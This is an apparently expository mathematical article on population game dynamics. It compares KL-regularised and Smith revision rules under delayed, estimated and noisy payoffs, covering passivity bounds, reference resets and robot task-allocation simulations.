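A population game has two components connected in a loop. The revision rule turns payoffs p into changes in the population state x, and the payoff mechanism turns those changes into new payoffs. The "power" flowing into the revision rule is ẋ·ṗ, where dots denote time derivatives. It is positive when, on balance, strategies with rising payoffs are gaining users.

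A revision rule has a surplus of η if there is a storage function S, never negative, such that

dS/dt ≤ ẋ·ṗ − η|ẋ|².

In words, the stored energy grows by no more than the energy supplied, less a loss that depends on how fast the population moves. A payoff mechanism has a deficit of ν if the energy it supplies over any period satisfies, roughly,

∫ ẋ·ṗ dt ≤ ν ∫ |ẋ|² dt + α,

where α depends only on conditions at the start of the period. Combining the two inequalities gives

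S(end) ≤ S(start) + α − (η − ν) ∫ |ẋ|² dt.

If η exceeds ν, the integral must stay finite because S cannot fall below zero. The movement therefore dies out, the delayed payoffs approach the true ones, and the population settles at a perturbed equilibrium. *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model* (Park, Martins and Shamma, 2019) proves this for a broad class of payoff mechanisms. Park and Leonard apply the result to the KL-regularised rule and to time-varying delays.

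With exact payoffs, a contractive game has a deficit of zero because ẋ·ṗ is never positive. Other games have a positive deficit even without delay, which a large enough surplus can offset. Park and colleagues give an example with three tasks, each of which needs a minimum number of agents before it yields much reward. Under the logit rule with η = 0.01, the population can settle at any of four states, three of them suboptimal. With η = 25, which exceeds the game's deficit, it always reaches the socially optimal state. That state is an even split, so the logit rule's uniform reference distribution does not bias it.

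### Why regularisation creates a surplus

For the KL-regularised rule, the storage function is

S(x, p) = max over z of [z·p − ηD(z‖θ)] − [x·p − ηD(x‖θ)].

This equals ηD(x‖z), where z is the mix that the rule selects, and is the same gap that Hofbauer and Sandholm tracked for the logit rule. Differentiating it, with ẋ = z − x, gives

dS/dt = ẋ·ṗ − η Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)(ln zᵢ − ln xᵢ).

Shares lie between zero and one, where the logarithm has a slope of at least one. Each term of the sum is therefore at least (zᵢ − xᵢ)², so the whole sum is at least |ẋ|² and the rule has a surplus of η. Because changes in shares add up to zero, the sum is in fact at least 2|ẋ|², and the convergence result would hold with 2η in place of η.

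The Smith rule also has a storage function, ½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢ[pⱼ − pᵢ]₊² when κ = 1, but its surplus is zero. Halving all the payoff differences halves the population's speed, so the loss that a surplus of η requires, η|ẋ|², falls to a quarter, but the energy that the Smith rule dissipates falls to an eighth. For any η > 0, the dissipation is therefore too small once payoffs are nearly equal.

Park, Shamma and Martins (2018) prove in *Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that, with three or more strategies, a rule cannot have a positive surplus if its rest points are exactly the best responses and it otherwise never moves towards lower average payoffs. The Smith rule meets both conditions, so it cannot have a positive surplus. The paper also adds a regularisation term to the payoffs that Smith agents compare, which gives the modified rule a positive surplus but makes its rest points perturbed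 equilibria.

With a surplus of zero, the Smith rule lacks the term −u(t) that steadied the logit drivers, though this does not mean that it always oscillates. On two identical roads, an imbalance u under the Smith rule follows du/dt = −k·u(t − d) near the Nash equilibrium, and its oscillations grow once kd exceeds π/2. A long enough delay therefore always destabilises the equilibrium, whereas the logit rule can remain stable under a constant delay of any length if η is large enough.

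Other designs increase stability without a fixed reference distribution. One modifies the replicator rule, a form of imitation in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. With exact payoffs, this rule never settles in standard rock-paper-scissors. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) adds a filtered version of recent payoffs to agents' accumulated scores. If the filter is strictly passive, a population that starts near an isolated Nash equilibrium with all strategies in use converges to it in any contractive game.

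This approach has limits similar to those of the Smith rule. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) shows that some non-contractive games have Nash equilibria that no stable filter of this kind can stabilise. A related rule that does not have to rest at Nash equilibria can stabilise a logit equilibrium in any game with smooth payoffs.

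### How large the deficits are

Park and Leonard's bound for delay follows from a short argument. With a constant delay d, the payoff change ṗ(t) depends on how the population was moving at time t − d. Let B be the largest factor by which the payoff function magnifies a change in the state. Then

ẋ(t)·ṗ(t) ≤ B|ẋ(t)||ẋ(t − d)| ≤ (B/2)(|ẋ(t)|² + |ẋ(t − d)|²).

Over a long period, the two squares have nearly the same total because one is a delayed copy of the other. Their totals differ by at most the movement during the d units before the period began, and this difference goes into α. The deficit is therefore at most B, about 4.19 for the road game, and η = 4.5 satisfies the condition. If the delay can shorten at a rate of up to r, the bound rises to B(2 + r)/2.

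This bound does not depend on the length of the delay, so a day-old traffic report and a month-old one require the same η, as long as the delay is constant. This generality makes the condition conservative, because it comes from assuming that late payoffs always push in the worst possible direction. Near the logit equilibrium of the road game, an η of about 0.93 is already enough for stability at every constant delay.

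For the running estimate, Park and Leonard assume a contractive game with linear payoffs, F(x) = Fx + b. The deficit is then at most ¼‖F − Fᵀ‖, where Fᵀ is the transpose of the payoff matrix and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix magnifies a vector. This bound depends only on the antisymmetric part of the matrix, in which strategy i's effect on j's payoff is the opposite of j's effect on i's. With exact payoffs, this part pushes the population at right angles to its movement and supplies no energy. A lag redirects some of that push along the direction of movement.

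Rock-paper-scissors has only an antisymmetric part, and its deficit is about 0.56, just below the chosen η of 0.6. The road game has no antisymmetric part, because an extra driver on route 1 slows route 2 exactly as much as an extra driver on route 2 slows route 1. If its drivers used a running estimate instead of delayed reports, the deficit would be zero. The Smith rule would then reach the Nash equilibrium without regularisation, by a theorem of Park, Martins and Shamma.

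*Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (Jeng and Martins, 2026) covers another class of payoff mechanisms, which extends potential games. Its energy functions work for any rule that rests exactly at best responses and otherwise moves towards higher average payoffs, so the analysis does not require knowing which rule the agents use. One example is a congestion game with a toll on growing traffic. The case for regularisation therefore depends on the kind of lag and the structure of the game.

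### Resetting the reference distribution

A large η protects against delay but holds the population near θ. Setting θ to the Nash equilibrium x* would remove this bias, but agents do not know x* in advance. Park and Leonard let them find it by repeatedly updating θ.

The agents start with some θ in which every strategy has a positive share, and they keep it fixed while they revise. The population approaches the perturbed equilibrium for that θ. When it is close enough, all agents reset θ to the current population state. The population then moves towards the perturbed equilibrium for the new θ, and the process repeats. The weight η stays the same throughout.

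The two-road example shows the effect. With η = 5 and an initial θ of (0.5, 0.5), the highway share settles at 66 per cent. Resetting θ to that state raises the share to 72 per cent, and further resets raise it to about 74 and then 74.5 per cent, approaching the Nash share of 75 per cent. Near the Nash share, each reset closes about 60 per cent of the remaining gap. With η = 20, each reset closes only about 27 per cent, so a larger η slows convergence but no longer changes the limit.

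To see why this works in general, suppose the population has reached the perturbed equilibrium x for the current θ. There, pᵢ − η ln(xᵢ/θᵢ) is the same for all strategies. Multiplying by x − x*, whose entries add up to zero, gives

(x − x*)·F(x) = η [D(x‖θ) + D(x*‖x) − D(x*‖θ)].

In a contractive game, (x − x*)·F(x) is at most (x − x*)·F(x*), which cannot be positive because x* is a Nash equilibrium. Hence

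D(x*‖x) ≤ D(x*‖θ) − D(x‖θ).

The new reference distribution x is therefore closer to the Nash equilibrium x* than the old one, by at least the divergence between the new and old reference distributions. Agents never reach the perturbed equilibrium exactly, so the algorithm allows a tolerance that reduces this progress by at most half. The divergence from x* falls with every reset and cannot go below zero, so the steps must shrink towards zero. If a reset no longer changes θ, the regularisation term vanishes and all strategies have equal payoffs.

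The argument so far does not rule out that the share of a good strategy could shrink to zero. Park and Leonard exclude this by requiring that the game either be contractive and have a Nash equilibrium that uses every strategy, or be strictly contractive. In the first case, a vanishing share would make the divergence from that equilibrium infinite. In the second, the Nash equilibrium is unique and the resets converge to it even if it leaves some strategies unused. The previous section's coordination game meets neither condition.

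A similar method is common in game-playing AI. As *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) explains, programs for large games such as Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, use a KL penalty to keep their strategy near a "magnet" strategy. To reach a Nash equilibrium, they either let the magnet slowly follow the current strategy or gradually reduce η. Reducing η would fail in the road game with delayed payoffs, because the oscillations return once η is small enough.

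### What the agents must know

To decide when to reset θ, the agents compute how much the best strategy gains over the population average, with the regularisation term included. They reset when this gain is at most (η/2)D(x‖θ), so the required precision increases as the steps get smaller.

Since agents see only late payoffs, they add a safety margin to the computed gain. With a delay, the margin is proportional to B, to the longest possible delay and to the fastest recent movement of the population. With a running estimate, it depends on B, γ, past movement and a bound on the payoffs. In both cases the margin disappears as the population comes to rest, so the agents either pass the test eventually or are already converging to a Nash equilibrium.

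The reset test requires much more information than the KL-regularised rule alone. Besides the payoffs, η and θ, it uses the current population state, its recent speed and bounds on the payoff function. Someone must also choose an η above the deficit without knowing the game exactly. A cautious estimate is safe but slows convergence, as Park and Leonard confirm by comparing two values of η in each game.

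All agents must also reset θ at the same moment. In the distributed version of the algorithm, each population runs the test on its own state and payoffs, so neither has to reveal them to the other. Agents tell their neighbours in a communication network when their population passed the test, then wait long enough for a message to cross the network twice before they reset θ to the state at the agreed time.

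### The simulations

With η = 4.5 and a delay of one unit, all the simulated paths in the road game reach the Nash equilibrium. Park and Leonard's measure of average payoff, which adds the averages of the two populations, rises to about −2.44 (−22/9), the highest value of any population state. At the logit equilibrium for the same η, the measure is about −2.62.

With η = 0.6 and the running estimate, the rock-paper-scissors populations also reach their Nash equilibrium, and the most that an opponent can gain falls to zero. Under the logit rule, neither happens, whether η is small or large.

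Park and Leonard repeat both experiments with 1,000 agents in each population and the distributed reset. The agents communicate over a random network every 0.1 time units. The population state again approaches the Nash equilibrium but fluctuates near it. The convergence theorems cover only the mean dynamic, not these finite-population fluctuations.

### Payoff errors that do not disappear

The theorems assume that if the population stops moving, the observed payoffs approach the true ones. Delays and running estimates satisfy this assumption, but a permanently faulty sensor does not, nor does random noise that stays as strong after the population has settled. Jeng and Martins make the same assumption, so their results for unregularised rules have the same limitation.

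With a constant shared error, repeatedly resetting θ leads to the wrong equilibrium. If the traffic report always understates the back road's time by two minutes, the resets bring the highway share to 70 per cent, the same as under the Smith rule. With η = 5 and θ fixed at the true Nash mix, the share would be 72 per cent. A fixed θ limits the effect of a payoff error, and resetting θ removes both the bias and this protection.

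Random noise also interferes with the test. For the commuters at η = 5, the remaining gain must fall below about eight seconds for the first reset and below about one second for the second. If the reported travel times fluctuate by a minute, agents will rarely pass even the first test, and θ will stay far from the Nash equilibrium. Resetting at fixed times would avoid the wait, but each new θ would then include the population's random deviation at that moment.

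A similar difficulty arises in learning algorithms with noisy feedback. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) notes that algorithms that perturb payoffs need the size of the perturbation to be carefully adjusted to reach a Nash equilibrium. For one such algorithm, the error bound under noisy feedback falls only at a rate of about T^(−1/10) in the number of rounds T, so halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

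Averaging payoffs over time is a more direct way to reduce random noise. Park, Martins and Shamma simulate electricity customers who follow the Smith rule and receive price signals with random noise of constant strength. Without smoothing, the average path over many runs ends some distance from the Nash equilibrium. Smoothing with a running estimate brings the endpoint closer and lowers the provider's average cost.

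Their game has a symmetric payoff matrix, so the lag from smoothing creates no deficit. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, the lag would create one, and the agents would need regularisation to stay stable. Since that deficit does not depend on γ, the agents could average over a longer period without increasing η, but each reset would then have to come later to let the estimate catch up.

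## The Smith rule with estimated payoffs: 3,000 agents sharing tasks

Regularisation can keep a population stable when its information is delayed, but so can keeping the Smith rule and having agents revise less often. The second approach retains the rule's main advantage, that it rests exactly at Nash equilibria. The Smith rule is also arguably the best one for agents who find switching burdensome.

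### A sense in which the Smith rule is optimal

*Optimal Strategy Revision in Population Games* (Barreiro-Gomez and Park, 2025) models an agent that wants the highest possible total payoff up to some time T. The agent chooses the rate at which it switches to each of the other strategies, and a rate of r reduces its payoff by ½r² per unit of time. At time T it also receives a final reward equal to the current payoff of its strategy.

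Let vᵢ be the best total that an agent now using strategy i can expect from now until T. Switching to strategy j at rate r brings an expected gain of r(vⱼ − vᵢ) per unit of time and costs ½r². The difference is largest at

r = [vⱼ − vᵢ]₊,

which is the Smith rule with future values in place of current payoffs. The values themselves follow from working backwards from T:

dvᵢ/dt = −Fᵢ(x) − ½ Σⱼ [vⱼ − vᵢ]₊², with vᵢ = Fᵢ(x) at time T.

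As the horizon shrinks to zero, only the final payoff remains, so the values equal current payoffs and the rule becomes the ordinary Smith rule. The ordinary rule is therefore optimal only for an agent that ignores future payoffs.

The result also depends on the form of the switching cost. If that cost is ½r²/xⱼ, which is lower for more popular strategies, the same calculation produces the imitative replicator rule. The KL-regularised rule is optimal too, if the penalty is for choosing a mix far from θ. With exact payoffs, the choice among unregularised rules often has little effect on where the population ends up. Jeng and Martins give the example of a rule that is almost pure imitation, with one per cent of the Smith rule added, which still leads to the Nash equilibria of any potential game.

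In standard rock-paper-scissors with a horizon of six time units, Barreiro-Gomez and Park find that the forward-looking rule oscillates less than the ordinary Smith rule and reaches the equilibrium sooner. They also prove that the population is close to the Nash equilibrium halfway through a long enough horizon if the game is contractive by a fixed margin and the equilibrium uses every strategy. For other contractive games, they suggest subtracting ε ln(xᵢ + δ) from each payoff, with small positive ε and δ. This regularising term is almost the same as the one the logit rule adds implicitly.

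The derivation assumes that agents know the payoff function exactly and that there are infinitely many of them, so that no single agent affects the population state. To look ahead, agents must predict everyone else's behaviour up to time T. Barreiro-Gomez and Park compute the predicted behaviour by repeatedly adjusting a guess, using 6,000 rounds for rock-paper-scissors. The derivation does not cover agents with wrong payoffs, and Barreiro-Gomez and Park list noisy observations as a problem for future work.

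### The task allocation game

Park (2024), in *Learning Equilibrium with Estimated Payoffs in Population Games*, studies the Smith rule in a game in which agents have to estimate payoffs. There are n tasks, such as patches of ground where robots collect rubbish. Jobs arrive at task i at a constant rate wᵢ, and agents on the task work them off. The backlog qᵢ follows

dqᵢ/dt = wᵢ − R · (exp(αqᵢ) − 1)/(exp(αqᵢ) + 1) · xᵢ^β.

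The fraction in the middle rises from 0 towards 1 as the backlog grows, because rubbish is easier to find when there is a lot of it. With β below 1, twice as many agents on a task do slightly less than twice as much work.

The payoff of a task is its backlog, pᵢ = qᵢ, so agents move to wherever the most work remains. Unlike travel times on the two roads, these payoffs depend on the past as well as on the current population state. Moving agents to a task changes how fast its backlog shrinks, and the payoff follows only gradually. (If one strategy serves several tasks at once, its payoff has to combine their backlogs, a design problem that *Payoff Mechanism Design for Coordination in Multi-Agent Task Allocation Games* (2023) takes up.)

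Park uses three tasks with R = 3.44, α = 0.036 and β = 0.91. The last two rows of the table follow from the equation above.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs arriving per time unit | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Starting backlog | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Smallest share of agents that can keep up | 12.0% | 25.7% | 55.1% |
| Share of agents at equilibrium | 12.9% | 27.7% | 59.4% |

At equilibrium, all three backlogs are equal, at about 94 jobs. In any other state with constant backlogs, at least one backlog is longer than this, because shortening one means taking agents from another task. The minimum shares of agents needed to keep the three backlogs from growing add up to 93 per cent, so a modest misallocation makes some backlog grow indefinitely.

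### Averaging the neighbours' estimates

Park simulates 3,000 agents. A random 10 per cent, the leaders, observe all the backlogs, and the others observe none. Any two agents are neighbours in a communication network with probability 0.1, and once per time unit each non-leader replaces its estimates with the average of its neighbours' previous estimates. All agents start with an estimate of zero for every task. Each agent applies the Smith rule to its own estimates, with κ = 1/400, so a perceived difference of 200 jobs leads to a switch with probability one half.

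A typical agent has about 300 neighbours, around 30 of them leaders, so each round of averaging removes about a tenth of a non-leader's error if the backlogs stay constant. If the backlogs change steadily, the estimates lag the true values by about ten time units. Nearly all of the 2,700 non-leaders have close to the same proportion of leaders among their neighbours, so they make the same error, and their estimates act in practice like one shared, delayed payoff signal.

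Park adds the errors to the mean dynamic as an extra term:

dxᵢ/dt = λ (Vᵢ(p, x) + ξᵢ).

Here Vᵢ is the net flow to task i per revision if everyone knew the true payoffs, and ξᵢ is the change in that flow due to wrong estimates. In a large population, ξᵢ depends on the average switching probabilities of the agents on each task, so tracking every individual is unnecessary.

The size of ξᵢ depends on how sharply the revision rule responds to payoffs. A rule has Lipschitz constant K if an error of size e in the payoff vector changes any one switching probability by at most K·e. For the Smith rule, K = √2κ, because the probability depends on the difference between two payoffs, and an error vector of length e can change a difference by at most √2e. Adding up the possible changes in arrivals and departures gives

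|ξᵢ| ≤ (n − 1) K ε̄,

where ε̄ is the average size of the agents' errors. (Park states the bound without the factor n − 1, which makes no difference to his argument.) With κ = 1/400 and an average error of ten jobs, the errors change the net flow to any task by at most 7 per cent of the population per average revision interval.

### Why slower revision helps

Park's theorem bounds the long-run distance of the backlogs and the population state from their equilibrium values, and this bound goes to zero as the revision rate λ goes to zero. The theorem covers the Smith rule and other passive rules whose rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria and which have a finite Lipschitz constant.

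The proof adds λ times the storage function S of the revision rule to a storage function E for the tasks, which is zero when every task completes jobs as fast as they arrive. Their sum changes at the rate

d(λS + E)/dt = −A − λ²B + λC.

A is the loss in the tasks and B is the loss in the revision rule, and neither is ever negative. C comes from the estimation errors and can be positive or negative, but it stays within fixed bounds. B has a factor of λ² and C has a factor of λ, so for small λ the error term is larger than anything the Smith rule can dissipate. A has no factor of λ and is positive whenever the backlogs are changing, so when λ is small enough, A dominates until the backlogs are almost constant. The stability comes from the tasks, where larger backlogs are easier to reduce, and the Smith rule contributes very little.

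Once the backlogs barely change, the averaging catches up and the errors become small. Each backlog then stays close to the level where arrivals balance completions for the current number of agents. This level falls as more agents join the task, so the slow population is in effect playing an ordinary contractive game with nearly exact payoffs. In such a game, the Smith rule approaches the equilibrium.

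A rough calculation for two tasks shows how slow the revision needs to be. Let D be the excess of one task's backlog over the other's, and let u be the share of agents on that task in excess of the equilibrium share, taken from the other task. Near equilibrium,

dD/dt = −aD − bu and du/dt = λkD(t − d),

where d is the lag in the estimates. With Park's parameters, a is about 0.003, b about 6.5, k about 0.001 and d about 10. For a short lag, swings die out only if a exceeds λbkd, which requires λ below about 0.05. Agents who arrive late keep joining a task after its backlog has shrunk, and the strength of this effect is proportional to λ, whereas the natural damping a does not depend on λ at all.

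Park's simulations compare one revision rate on each side of this boundary. With λ = 1, agents revise about once per round of communication. The largest backlog falls steeply at first because agents quickly move to task 3, but later it tends to oscillate and stays higher than with slower revision. With λ = 0.01, an agent revises once every 100 time units on average. The largest backlog overshoots more at the start because the initial even split leaves task 3 with far fewer than the 55 per cent of agents it needs, and task 3's backlog grows for roughly the first hundred time units. In the long run, the largest backlog is lower than with λ = 1.

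Lowering the revision rate λ also works for drivers who use the Smith rule and receive delayed payoffs on two identical roads. Their response to an imbalance is proportional to λ, so halving λ doubles the delay at which oscillations start to grow.

### A revision rate that falls over time

Fast revision helps at the start and slow revision helps later, so Park starts with λ = 1 and lowers the rate in stages. A well-informed agent, such as a leader, checks the loss B, which indicates how much the population would still be moving under the Smith rule with true payoffs. If B has fallen below 0.01, the agent multiplies λ by a fixed factor below one and sends the new rate through the network.

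Each stage must also last at least τ/λ, where τ is a constant. Each agent then revises at least τ times per stage on average, and its chance of revising at least once during the shortest possible stage is 1 − exp(−τ). The population therefore keeps revising in every stage even as λ approaches zero.

Park tries three settings. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from them.

| Factor and τ | Chance of revising in the shortest stage | Shortest time for λ to fall from 1 to 0.01 | Result |
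|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 18% | about 90 | Large overshoot in the backlogs |
| 0.95 and 1.0 | 63% | about 1,900 | Steeper early fall |
| 0.99 and 1.4 | 75% | about 14,000 | Slow convergence |

The backlogs and the population state approach equilibrium in all three cases. The large overshoot in the first is probably related to the test. At the starting state, B is about 16, and with an even split it would pass 0.01 once the largest and smallest backlogs were about 17 jobs apart. But backlogs can also be this close briefly as they cross, while the shares of agents are still wrong. If a schedule makes several large cuts at that point, the agents can't correct the shares quickly.

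An agent can perform the test without knowing the equations for the backlogs, but needs good estimates of both the backlogs and the population state. The theorem on small λ does not cover how fast to lower the rate, and Park leaves the best schedule open.

### When switching itself takes time

Park (2022), in *Tuning Rate of Strategy Revision in Population Games*, had earlier slowed revision to counter a different kind of delay. In that paper, agents know current payoffs exactly, but a robot that changes task has to travel to the new location and does no work on the way. While robots travel, the shares of agents at work add up to less than one, and payoffs depend only on those shares.

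In his example, agents play rock-paper-scissors, where they gain 2 for a win and lose 1 for a defeat. Switching takes one or two time units, depending on the pair of strategies. Under the Smith rule with κ = 1/4 and λ = 1, the population oscillates around the Nash equilibrium, and a share of agents remains in transit. At λ = 0.5, the oscillation and the share in transit are both smaller but persist.

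Slower revision helps because the disturbance from agents in transit has a bound that shrinks faster than the useful movement as λ falls. The number of agents in transit changes only when departures differ from arrivals, and current arrivals are the departures from one travel time earlier. Departures are proportional to λ, and the population state changes over the travel time by an amount also proportional to λ, so the difference between departures and arrivals is at most of order λ². The population's movement towards better strategies is of order λ. Halving λ therefore halves this movement but cuts the bound on the disturbance to a quarter.

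Park's algorithm balances the two. In a contractive game, the storage function of the Smith rule, divided by λ, falls at a rate of at least λ(B − λf), where B is again the loss in the revision rule and f bounds the effect of the agents in transit. This bound is highest at λ = B/(2f). After each change in λ, the agents wait at least twice the longest travel time, then set λ to B/(2f) if its current value has become too large to guarantee a decrease. Park proves that the population reaches the set of Nash equilibria in every contractive game satisfying his smoothness condition, and that the share of agents in transit goes to zero.

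Securing this guarantee slows the population down. Near an equilibrium that uses all strategies, B falls with the cube of the payoff differences and f falls only in proportion to them, so the chosen λ shrinks roughly with their square, and the population moves more slowly as it approaches the equilibrium. Park points out that the algorithm optimises a bound used in the proof and may not give the fastest convergence.

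### Errors that slower revision cannot remove

The 2024 theorem assumes that every agent's estimation error is bounded and disappears once the backlogs settle. Averaging satisfies this assumption if the network is fixed and connected and the leaders observe the true backlogs. The assumption fails if the leaders' sensors always overstate task 3's backlog by ten jobs. The agents then come to rest with task 3's true backlog ten jobs below the others. This rest point is the same for every λ, because λ multiplies both the correct flow and the error.

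Lowering λ only partly helps when random errors persist. If a shared error changes quickly, a slowly revising population responds mainly to its average effect, so the fluctuations shrink. But lowering λ does not remove the bias that mean-zero errors cause under the Smith rule.

The theorem also describes an infinite population. With 3,000 agents, the shares can come within a small fraction of a per cent of their equilibrium values, and Park's simulations behave as the theorem predicts. Ten agents could not keep up with the same three tasks under any fixed allocation, because task 1 needs at least two agents, task 2 three and task 3 six, for a total of eleven. They would have to keep rotating between tasks. Slower revision would then make matters worse, because the backlogs of the understaffed tasks would grow for longer between switches.

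## The KL-regularised rule against the Smith rule: ten agents sharing tasks

Slower revision works for 3,000 agents, but ten agents cannot keep up with the three tasks under any fixed allocation. For small populations, Park and Bezerra use the KL-regularised rule. They consider the Smith rule optimal when payoffs are exact and the number of agents is unlimited, but argue that the KL-regularised rule is better suited to noisy payoffs and few agents. They look for the revision rate λ and regularisation weight η that minimise the largest backlog in the long run.

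### The set-up

The tasks have the same arrival rates, working speeds and starting backlogs as in the 3,000-agent simulations, but the population has 10, 20 or 40 agents. One agent in ten, chosen at random, observes the backlogs, and the others again average their neighbours' estimates. Any two agents are neighbours with probability 0.2, and the network must be connected.

Revision also has a delay of d = 10 time units, so each switch reflects estimates from 10 time units earlier. The reference distribution θ is set to the equilibrium shares, x* ≈ (0.13, 0.28, 0.59).

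Population size affects more than the random fluctuations, as the following calculations from the set-up show.

| Number of agents | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who observe the backlogs | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average number of neighbours, before requiring a connected network | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Agents needed for a fixed allocation to keep up | 11 | 21 | 39 |

The last row gives the smallest workable number of agents on each task, rounded up. A population of 20 would need 3, 6 and 12 agents on the three tasks, a total of 21, one more than it has. Only the population of 40 can keep all three backlogs bounded without any agent switching tasks. In the smaller populations, agents must keep switching, so some of the switching that looks like noise is necessary.

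### What the simulations show

Park and Bezerra plot the largest of the three backlogs over 10,000 time units in four comparisons.

In the main comparison, with ten agents, the KL-regularised rule (η = 0.04, λ = 0.1) handles noisy payoffs better than the Smith rule (λ = 1).

Another panel shows results for η = 0.001, 0.04 and 10, again with ten agents and with λ kept at 0.1. Raising η lowers the long-run level of the largest backlog, but a very large η makes the backlog more variable.

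Changing λ with η fixed at 0.04 produces a similar trade-off. Across the rates 1, 0.1 and 0.01, lower rates reduce the long-run level, but too low a rate increases the variance.

In the last comparison, populations of 10, 20 and 40 agents all use η = 0.04 and λ = 0.1. Larger populations have lower and steadier backlogs. This result does not isolate the effect of random fluctuations, because the larger populations also have more observers and better-connected networks. With ten agents, the single observer's reading may have to pass through several other agents, each of whom averages it with older values.

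### How η limits the effect of payoff errors

Suppose agents act on an estimate p̂ when the true payoffs are p. Write C(p) for the mix that the KL-regularised rule selects at payoffs p. Park and Bezerra bound the resulting error in the choice probabilities by

|C(p̂) − C(p)| ≤ |p̂ − p|/η.

Doubling η therefore halves the largest possible effect of a given payoff error. The bound is applied with the estimate from d time units ago in place of p̂, so it covers both estimation error and delay.

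The bound follows from the log-sum-exp function,

η ln Σₖ θₖ exp(pₖ/η),

which is a smooth approximation to the highest payoff. Its derivative with respect to pᵢ is exactly the probability zᵢ with which the rule selects strategy i. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, used this connection to work out how strongly the logit rule responds to payoffs. Their result carries over to the KL-regularised rule, because θ only adds a constant to each payoff.

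Differentiating once more gives the response to an error. If the payoffs change by a small vector v, each probability changes by

zᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)/η, where v̄ = Σₖ zₖvₖ.

The matrix behind this formula is symmetric, so the most it can stretch a vector is the maximum of Var_z(v)/η over all vectors v of length one, where Var_z(v) is the variance of the entries of v under the probabilities z. This variance is at most the mean of the squared entries, which is at most one because v has length one. The maximum is therefore at most 1/η, which gives the factor 1/η.

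Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, showed that the factor can be halved to 1/(2η). For Euclidean length, this follows from a bound on variance. The variance of a set of numbers is at most a quarter of the squared difference between the largest and the smallest. For a vector of length one, that squared difference is at most 2, so the variance is at most one half. Nair also proved that no smaller constant works for all payoffs. The worst case is an even split between two strategies when all others have much lower payoffs. Near the equilibrium of the three-task game, the factor is about 0.39/η.

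The Smith rule also limits the effect of payoff errors through the constant κ that scales its switching probabilities. A small enough κ makes a Smith agent arbitrarily insensitive to these errors, so a bound on their effect does not by itself favour regularisation.

### The units of η

The payoffs in this game are numbers of jobs, so η is also in jobs. Taken literally, η = 0.04 means that one extra job multiplies the odds of choosing a task by exp(25), or about 70 billion. Agents would almost always choose the task with the largest estimated backlog. Even Nair's tighter bound only limits the change in choice probabilities from a one-job error to 12.5, and two probability distributions can never be more than about 1.41 apart.

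Such a sharp response should also cause large oscillations. Consider a large population that knows the payoffs exactly but acts on them ten time units late. Let D be a small deviation of the backlogs from equilibrium, in the direction to which the rule responds most strongly, and let u be the matching deviation of the shares. Roughly,

dD/dt = −aD − bu and du/dt = −λu + λ(m/η)D(t − 10),

with a ≈ 0.003, b ≈ 3.2 and m ≈ 0.39. Solving for the point where oscillations neither grow nor shrink gives η ≈ 11 jobs at λ = 0.1. The threshold is between 8 and 10 jobs at λ = 1 and λ = 0.01, so over this range the revision rate makes little difference. Any delay in the estimates raises it further.

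Park and Bezerra do not mention rescaling the payoffs, but their results make more sense if they did. Dividing the payoffs by 300, the largest starting backlog, would make η = 0.04 equivalent to 12 jobs, η = 0.001 to 0.3 jobs and η = 10 to 3,000 jobs. Agents would then overreact at the lowest setting and practically ignore payoffs at the highest, which fits the reported behaviour. Without rescaling, agents at 0.001 and 0.04 would both choose the largest estimated backlog nearly every time, and it would be hard to explain why one setting does better than the other. The calculations below therefore treat η = 0.04 as 12 jobs, but this is an inference.

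### The theorem on noise

Park and Bezerra's theorem concerns the gap between the population state x and C(p), the mix that the rule would select at the true current payoffs. For any time span from 0 to T,

∫₀ᵀ |C(p) − x|² dt ≤ (1/(λ²η)) · (α + ∫₀ᵀ |g| dt).

The left-hand side adds up the squared gap over time. Here x is a continuous path that joins the population's successive states by straight lines. On the right, α depends on the starting conditions, and g combines the effects of three errors:

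- ε, the difference between the random movement of a finite population and its average movement
- v, the change in the choice probabilities caused by wrong or late payoffs, which is the error that the 1/η bound covers
- δ, the error in the backlog equations from using the continuous path instead of the true state

As in Park's theorem for the Smith rule, the proof uses the sum λS + E, where S is the storage function of the revision rule and E is that of the tasks. Without errors, this sum falls at a rate of at least λ²η|C(p) − x|², and errors can raise its rate of change by up to |g|. Since the sum starts at α and cannot become negative, integrating over time and dividing by λ²η gives the bound. The same steps give no bound for the Smith rule, because its surplus is zero.

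Following the errors through the calculation gives

g/(λ²η) = (∇ₓS/η − ṗ/(λη)) · (ε + v) + (∇_qE + ẋ) · δ/(λ²η),

where ∇ₓS and ∇_qE are the gradients of the storage functions with respect to the population state and the backlogs.

Lowering λ has mixed effects. The errors enter the equation of motion as λ(ε + v), so each error moves the population less when revision is slower. But the population also takes longer to correct a deviation, which appears in the bound as the factors 1/λ and 1/λ². Park and Bezerra suggest compensating for a lower λ with a higher η.

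### When η is very large

Park and Bezerra's proposition describes what happens if one makes η as large as possible, as the factor 1/η in the theorem might suggest. As η grows, C(p) approaches θ = x* at any payoffs, so each revising agent draws a task at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

Once every agent has revised at least once, their choices are independent draws from x*. The number of agents on task i then has a binomial distribution, and the share xᵢ has variance xᵢ*(1 − xᵢ*)/N. Adding up over the tasks gives a total variance of

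(1 − Σᵢ xᵢ*²)/N.

For the three tasks, this is about 0.056 with ten agents and 0.014 with forty. The typical distance between the population state and x* is the square root of this, about 0.24 with ten agents and 0.12 with forty. With ten agents, task 1 has nobody working on it about a quarter of the time.

The revision rate does not appear in this formula, but it determines how long each deviation lasts. At λ = 0.01, an agent keeps its task for 100 time units on average before it next revises, and the backlog of an understaffed task grows all the while. In a linear approximation, the backlog of task i has variance

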